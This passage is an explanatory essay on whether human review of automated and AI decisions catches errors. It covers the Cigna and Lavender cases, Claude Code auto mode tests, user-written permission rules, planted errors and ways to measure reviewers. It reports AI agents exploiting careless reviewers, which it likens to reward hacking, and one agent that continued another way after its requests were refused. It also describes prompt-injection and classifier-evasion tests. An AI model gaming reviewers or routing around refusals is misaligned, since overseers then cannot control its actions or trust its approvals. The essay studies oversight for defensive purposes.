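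The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When assessing this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Solely automated decisions are generally lawful in the UK, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. If a person approves a decision without meaningful involvement, the decision could be unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies, while in the UK the organisation would usually just have to provide these safeguards.

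All of these rules require more than a reviewer's presence, but none expressly requires proof that she detects errors. Meaningful involvement is also different from good judgment. A reviewer who reads every file, has full authority and reverses some decisions is clearly involved, whether or not the decisions she reverses were mistaken. The EDPS does define meaningful oversight as involvement that improves decisions, though it says that its guide is not a legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time and whether their employer encourages them to challenge the system.

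### Denials in 1.2 seconds and targets in 20

A case at the American health insurer Cigna shows how approval can become a formality. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and sent mismatched claims to a company doctor for denial. According to internal records cited in the report, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 at a time.

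Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. Cigna said the reviews did not deny anyone care, since they took place after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. Patients sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

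The second case comes from *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system called Lavender that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target before approving it, did dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, even though the army had found the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

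The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the relevant legal definitions. This conflicts with the account of the officers, who spoke anonymously.

A very short review time can show that the reviewer didn't read the record. A typical adult reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, so if Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim is correct, its doctors can't have read most of the patients' records. But a doctor with that average could have signed off 49 claims in a fraction of a second each and spent most of a minute on the fiftieth. The average also doesn't show whether the doctor had already seen a case, or whether somebody else had examined it carefully first.

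The content of the check may matter more than its length. If officers only confirmed that a target was male, 20 seconds was enough time, but the check could not have revealed that the system had picked the wrong man, even if it had lasted ten minutes. At Cigna, checking a diagnosis against a list required no medical judgment, so a doctor's signature added little unless the doctor also considered why this patient might need a test that wasn't on the list.

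A longer review isn't necessarily a good one. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a full log typically took 39 seconds per request and still approved about a third of the unsafe ones. Evidence about patent examiners is more useful because it shows what happens when people have less time for the same kind of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on promotions that reduced the hours examiners had for each application. Promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A steady fall in review time is therefore a good reason to test the reviewers, even if no specific number of seconds separates good reviews from bad ones.

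### How an empty approval can do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues that an approval that catches nothing can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they relied on people to do things that evidence shows people do poorly. He argues that such policies create a false sense of security and help governments justify using flawed algorithms. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it before relying on them to do so.

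Naito's model helps to explain how an organisation could believe that its review is working. Let V be the number of items, p the share that contain an error and d the share of errors that reviewers catch. The organisation sees V × p × d errors, because those are the ones its reviewers report. The number that get through is V × p × (1 − d). Suppose that AI triples the number of items and that overloaded reviewers start to miss more:

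| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with an error | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 5 | 3 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 27 |

In this invented example, reports of errors fall while missed errors rise more than fivefold. A manager who looks only at the reports might conclude that the AI has improved and send the reviewers even more work.

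False assurance makes review worse than none only if it leads the organisation to let in more errors than the reviewers remove. Suppose that having a reviewer leads a company to test its AI less, and that this multiplies the number of errors by k. More errors then get through than without a reviewer if

k > 1 / (1 − d).

Adding a reviewer who catches half of the errors would let more errors through only if false assurance more than doubled the number of errors. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, an increase of about 16% would be enough. Weak reviewers are therefore the most likely to do harm through false assurance. Green's argument would be stronger with measurements of this increase, which would require comparing how carefully organisations test similar systems with and without human review.

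In Europe, approval without meaningful review might also deprive people of legal protections. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions. If a bank persuades a regulator that its clerk was meaningfully involved when she wasn't, the customer loses those protections. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests presuming that a process is automated whenever people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, so that the deployer has to provide effective oversight.

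#### Blame without control

Another harm is that a person working within an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Naito summarises the idea as someone who takes on responsibility without keeping meaningful control.

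According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A clerk who isn't allowed to override a decision, or whose screen leaves out important facts, therefore isn't responsible for the result, even if her name is on the approval. Her employer may be responsible if it had the power and knowledge to give her better information or more time.

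When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators criticised both her distraction and a system design that did too little to ensure she was watching the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control and misused it, but Uber had given her a job in which long uneventful periods made inattention likely, as could have been predicted from research on vigilance.

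The threat of blame could make reviewers more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also discourage them from intervening. If a reviewer has to write a report only when she overrides the AI, agreeing with it is easier and safer for her. Reviewers may also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversaw a drone that crashed, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. Someone who feels that her approval makes no difference has little reason to review carefully, although the study measured only how responsible people felt, not how carefully they would have worked afterwards.

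#### When approvals become training data

Careless approvals could also affect future AI systems. Training on them could teach agents to write the confident, easily skimmed plans that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, which would encourage reviewers to look even less closely and create a feedback loop. This can happen whenever an approval doesn't show that the action was correct and properly examined, which is what developers want. The agent would be exploiting the human reviewer, which Mitchell and colleagues compare to reward hacking, where an AI system learns to score well without doing the task as intended.

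The feedback loop between approvals and an agent's behaviour depends on how reviewers fail. A reviewer who approves everything gives every action the same score, so her approvals can't favour one style over another. A reviewer who still rejects some items but judges them by how they sound is more dangerous here, because an agent can then earn more approvals by changing its explanation instead of its behaviour. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to overlook, but the research on concealed failures that Mitchell and colleagues cite didn't show that careless approvals had caused the concealment.

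This argument rests on known mechanisms, and no one has measured the whole loop in a deployed agent. Companies also train models on feedback from other AI systems, which reduces the influence of tired users but doesn't remove it. Developers could break the loop by comparing a sample of approvals with an independent check of the same actions before using them for training. If the approved actions are no safer than the rejected ones, the approvals shouldn't count as evidence of quality.

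### Why keep a weak reviewer?

The most direct reason to keep a weak reviewer is that she catches some errors. If an AI system makes 1,000 dangerous errors and nothing else stops them, a reviewer who catches 13.6% stops 136, which may be well worth her salary. The benefit is much smaller if another safeguard catches the same errors. Anthropic's testers blocked only six dangerous commands that its automated checker had allowed, out of 116. A reviewer with information the checker lacks, such as a user who remembers her own instructions, might catch more of the errors it misses.

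Some people would accept nominal review as long as the AI makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Naito replies that in fields where errors are very costly, the total number of failures matters more than the rate. If AI halves the error rate while the number of decisions triples, there will be 50% more errors. This is a good reason not to assume that a better AI needs less supervision, but it doesn't show that a reviewer who catches nothing helps, and some of the extra decisions may be valuable. An organisation that believes its AI is safe enough without review could say so and defend that claim with evidence, instead of presenting somebody's signature as a safeguard.

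A named reviewer also gives the organisation someone who can explain what happened. Software can record which rule denied a claim, but a doctor can say whether she considered the patient's history and can warn her employer that the rule is wrong. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk, so holding the reviewer responsible need not excuse the people who designed her job. For this accountability to work, she must be able to admit without punishment that she had no time to read a file. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system left one person so many alerts to handle before asking why she missed one.

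*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, warns that the oversight the Act envisages could become an illusion of control, but still considers human oversight a necessary safeguard. One reason to keep people involved is that those affected by a decision can supply facts that neither the AI nor the first reviewer had. A patient who appeals can explain why her doctor ordered an unusual test, and a benefit claimant can show that his income varied from month to month. The person hearing the appeal examines a specific objection instead of searching thousands of routine cases for a rare mistake.

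The right to contest a decision can't replace the first review, because most people don't use it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal one type of denial. If every denial were wrong and half of the appeals succeeded, more than 97% of the errors would remain. People also can't appeal a decision they never hear about, and an appeal can't help someone already killed in an air strike. When a decision can't be undone, the reviewer has to understand it before approving it.

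## Which changes to human review have been shown to work?

To understand a decision before approving it, a reviewer needs to see it in a form she can judge and be paying attention. Some remedies change what she sees, for example by removing needless alerts or combining many small approvals into one large one. Others, such as breaks and planted errors, try to keep her attentive. Many tests of these remedies measured the number of prompts or how reviewers felt, but reviewers can get fewer prompts and feel better without catching more errors.

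### Do fewer alerts lead to better decisions?

To test whether removing less relevant alerts makes prescribing safer, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands switched, in random order, to a system that warned doctors only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, those treated under the new system received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 for those treated under the old one. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

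This trial is the best evidence that more selective alerts improve decisions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing alerts. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so doctors in the other four went from no interaction alerts to a few relevant ones. The trial also counted risky drug combinations and didn't measure how many patients were injured.

Removing alerts may also change very little. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of the doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by the volume of alerts, and 55% said they dismissed them unread. The researchers then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests the removed alerts had done little good, which is a reason to remove them, but there was no sign that doctors paid more attention to the alerts that remained. The study compared periods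 before and after the change, without random assignment, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

Making alerts more relevant may matter more than reducing their number. In one project that ranked alerts by severity, acceptance rose by 50% even though the number of alerts rose by 60%. Other attempts to reduce unhelpful alerts had limited or mixed results. In a randomised pilot covering 9,270 hospital admissions, software predicted when a repeat blood count would show nothing new and alerted doctors only then. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, compared with 1.82 in the control group. Doctors evidently acted on these well-targeted alerts, though the pilot did not test whether they also paid more attention to other alerts.

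Hospitals can also make an alert less intrusive, for instance by replacing a pop-up with an icon, but staff then respond to it less. A randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center compared pop-ups with icons in 596 clinical encounters with patients whom software had flagged as at high risk of suicide. The pop-ups prompted more risk evaluations, according to EMJ, a medical publisher. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* likewise found that staff responded much more to interrupting reminders than to passive ones. Postponing a reminder saved them no time, partly because it came back. A hospital that replaces every pop-up with an icon will probably get fewer complaints, but also fewer responses to important alerts.

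### Automated checks instead of prompts

Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to approval prompts. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged for review. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

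Unlike the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment, these users had their own work at stake. However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the overall rate of serious harm in each mode is

share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm.

Anthropic doesn't publish what share of sessions its software flagged in either mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rates would be about equal. Users also chose their own mode, and those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves would have done more of their dangerous work under manual approval. Anthropic doesn't publish session counts either, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, and the grading model may have made mistakes.

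Automated checks miss dangerous actions too. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it further by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more context, such as the state of the user's files, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

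Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence that auto mode prevents prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated review can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer, a reduction of about 70%.

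Reducing the number of prompts doesn't make the remaining ones easier to judge. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

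Showing more context helps with such prompts, as an experiment with volunteers by Hossain and colleagues found, but it slows each decision. Removing prompts can also create more review work for colleagues. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive to begin with, but their colleagues still have to review the extra code.

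### Larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it acts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They also decide once instead of dozens of times. People may therefore read plans more closely than commands.

But the two rates could differ this much even if people read both with equal care. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, however they are presented. If she rejects a plan whenever she objects to at least one of its 16 steps, the share of plans she rejects is

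1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. They may prefer a different design or realise they forgot to mention a requirement. People who ask for plans may be more careful than other users or have more complicated tasks. To test whether reviewing larger decisions improves detection, researchers could show some users a dangerous step within a plan and others the same step in a single prompt, then compare how often each group catches it.

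An agent can depart from its plan even after a person has read the plan carefully. Reviewing a finished batch of work can reveal such departures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batches because people can then judge related actions together, which they expect to improve engagement and judgment. But reviewers of a large batch have to decide where to look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers graded by an AI system, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers did not measure whether those strategies caught more errors.

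### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also decide once about a whole type of action, such as spending money, and let software apply the rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

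One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to participants. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
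|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but it is unclear whether they saved time overall.

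The main reason was that people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Every action involving private information was overreach, and a "never" rule would have blocked all of these actions without interfering with the tasks. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule, although they couldn't know beforehand which actions it would cover.

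The reason they then approved so much is less clear. People who set a "never" rule saw no prompts for that category, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more willing to say yes. This can't explain the whole gap, because even counting automatic decisions, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

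Participants welcomed some of the assistant's overreach. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about a call to the airport approved it, as did 88% of the group asked to approve every action. But people also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants judged examples of the assistant's actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" to an example and was later asked to approve the same overreach. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

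People in the automated review group saw fewer routine prompts, but they blocked no more overreach than people who saw every action. The model approved eight of the 11 necessary actions itself and sent the other three to the participant, along with all seven overreach actions. Seven of the 10 prompts therefore deserved a refusal, compared with seven of 18 for people who saw every action. With only 18 actions, neither group had much time to become tired or habituated, so the study can't show what would happen after several hundred.

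Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, but the results were similar without them. The simulation had no real consequences, and its rules always matched the right category, which real software would do less reliably. In a separate test with simulated "never" rules, Yan's classifier failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

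### Breaks and rotation

EU rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of inspecting baggage X-rays, which fits Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break could restore detection. Direct tests of the limit give it little support. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners did a simulated 60-minute task, some with ten-minute breaks and others without. Detection did not decline in either group, but the breaks reduced distress, which may be reason enough to offer them.

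In a four-month field study at an international airport, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The hit rate of those who worked longer stayed stable when the workload was low or average. When it was high, they compensated by inspecting images faster, and their hit rate fell. Workload may therefore be a better guide than time worked to when someone needs a break.

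The surroundings may matter too. In two years of records on 1,706 screeners, those who worked in quiet, remote offices detected more planted threats than those at noisy checkpoints, and took longer over each image. The comparison doesn't show whether the quiet itself caused these differences.

These results apply to trained people who search images, not to programmers who answer prompts. Breaks also take up working time, and they can't restore missing context or undo a habit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between AI-assisted work and the same work without AI, which might preserve their skill as well as their attention, but they don't test any of their proposed remedies in the paper.

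### Planted errors

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then learn whether they caught it, which is feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports also use the results to identify weak performers. At many of these airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate need further training and must pass a test before they return to work.

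Planting threats should also make screeners less reluctant to report one. The reviewer in the earlier example has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.96 and tries to make about as many misses as false alarms. With ten dangerous requests among 1,000, she catches about three. If her employer plants 40 more, the share of dangerous requests rises from 1% to nearly 5%. With the same strategy, she then catches half of the 50 dangerous requests, including about five of the ten real ones. But she also refuses about 25 harmless requests instead of seven and has 40 extra requests to review.

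That gain depends on her not being able to tell planted requests from real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Some guns seemed to pass through other objects, while others lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide one. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of a bag. Screeners at this airport found 88% of planted threats, but if they learned to look for these flaws, that figure would overstate the share of real threats they catch. The programmer could likewise recognise a planted command if it had nothing to do with her task.

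Scores on planted threats reflect real skill. In a study of 728 screeners, these scores predicted how well people did in covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. The study can't show how much planted threats improve detection, because that would require a comparison with similar screeners who never see them.

For AI agents, an organisation must also make sure that a planted action can't run even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this in its experiment.

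### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Planted errors encourage people to look for mistakes, but someone who looks may still defer to the AI. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them to give their own answer first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment, in which 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Overall, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

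In a later experiment with specialists, this method seems to have made people more attached to their own view without making them better at recognising good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI advice. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer did not make the task take longer.

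This remedy suits diagnosis, where a doctor can form a view from the same scan the AI examined. It suits approval prompts less well, because a programmer who hasn't seen the command has nothing to judge. She could instead read the command and predict what it will change before the software shows its likely effects. Neither method would help a reviewer who lacks the facts or skill to reach a sound first judgment.

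### A second reader

A second person can catch what the first one missed. If each reader catches a share d of the errors, and what one misses has no bearing on what the other misses, together they catch

1 − (1 − d)².

Two readers would cost about twice as much as one. Together they would catch 75% of the errors if each catches half, but only about 25% if each catches 13.6%.

In practice, errors that one reader misses tend to be hard for a second reader to catch too. Anthropic's experiment shows this for a person and a classifier. Testers blocked 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116. Two people may overlap even more if they have the same training and read the same summary. A second reader who can see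 that a colleague has already approved an item also has a reason to check it less carefully.

In mammography screening, AI scores can be used to decide which examinations get a second reader. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose first results Lång and colleagues published in 2023, about 80,000 women received either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the standard group, and the AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings.

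The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the better detection may have had little to do with how the trial assigned readers. Still, the result suggests that a programme can remove many second readings without losing detection if its risk scores are good. An organisation reviewing AI agents could reserve a second reviewer for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, if it can identify them. A second reviewer won't help if both people rely on the same false report from the agent.

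### How can an organisation measure its own review?

An organisation can't tell which of these remedies works for its own reviewers by watching the approval rate. Hospitals have the same problem with alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a way to measure alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Most of the reviews reported measures such as override rates, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

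That definition distinguishes a decline in detection from a detection rate that was low from the start, but both matter. A reviewer who always caught 15% of dangerous requests would show no fatigue and still offer little protection. An organisation therefore needs to measure the detection rate itself. It also needs to measure how often reviewers reject harmless items, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error.

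Comparing individual reviewers takes more planted errors than most managers would expect. In the study of 728 airport screeners, a score needed about 100 planted threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them instead of luck. With R for reliability and n for the number of planted items, the standard formula is

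R / (1 − R) = n × k,

where k is constant for a given kind of test. If k is the same as for the screeners, ten planted errors give a reliability of only 0.19, and 200 give 0.82. A person who reviews 240 items a day, of which about 4% are planted, would need around two working weeks to see 100 of them.

Planted errors can't reveal problems that nobody thought to plant, so the organisation should also audit a random sample of real approvals. The auditor needs more time and information than the original reviewer had and, ideally, shouldn't know which items were approved.

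Random audits need large samples when errors are rare. In the earlier example, a reviewer caught five of ten dangerous requests and approved 970 requests in all, including the five she missed. An audit of 100 of those approvals has only a 42% chance of including any of the five. If an audit of 200 finds one, the best estimate is that about five got through and that she detected about 50%, but the margin of error is wide. Auditing more of the high-risk approvals gives better information for the same effort, as long as the organisation corrects for the uneven sampling.

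Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend more time on complex actions than on simple ones, and whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Reviewers may be paying less attention if they don't spend longer on complex actions or if their review times fall, but falling times could also mean that they have become more skilled. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends tracking how many alerts people receive, how long they take to respond, why they override alerts and what happens afterwards.

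| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted errors | How many known errors reviewers catch | Reviewers may recognise the planted items |
| Rejections of harmless items | Whether reviewers catch errors by refusing too much | Auditors may disagree about what is harmless |
| Review time by difficulty | Whether harder items get more attention | Someone can leave an item open without reading it |
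| Audit of random approvals | Which real errors get through | Small samples may contain none |

All of these measures require employers to watch their reviewers closely. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge job performance, and that the measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. For example, a screener who could be sent for retraining has good reason to learn to recognize planted images, and a programmer with a minimum review time can open a request and do something else until the time is up.

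Reporting results for whole teams would reduce both risks and require fewer planted errors per person. If ten similarly skilled reviewers see ten planted errors each and catch half of them, the 95% confidence interval for the team's detection rate runs from about 40% to 60%. Ten errors are too few to give a useful estimate for any one reviewer. Team results can also point to causes that no reviewer controls. If most of the team misses the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the information on their screens, or the time they have to read it, than one person's carelessness.
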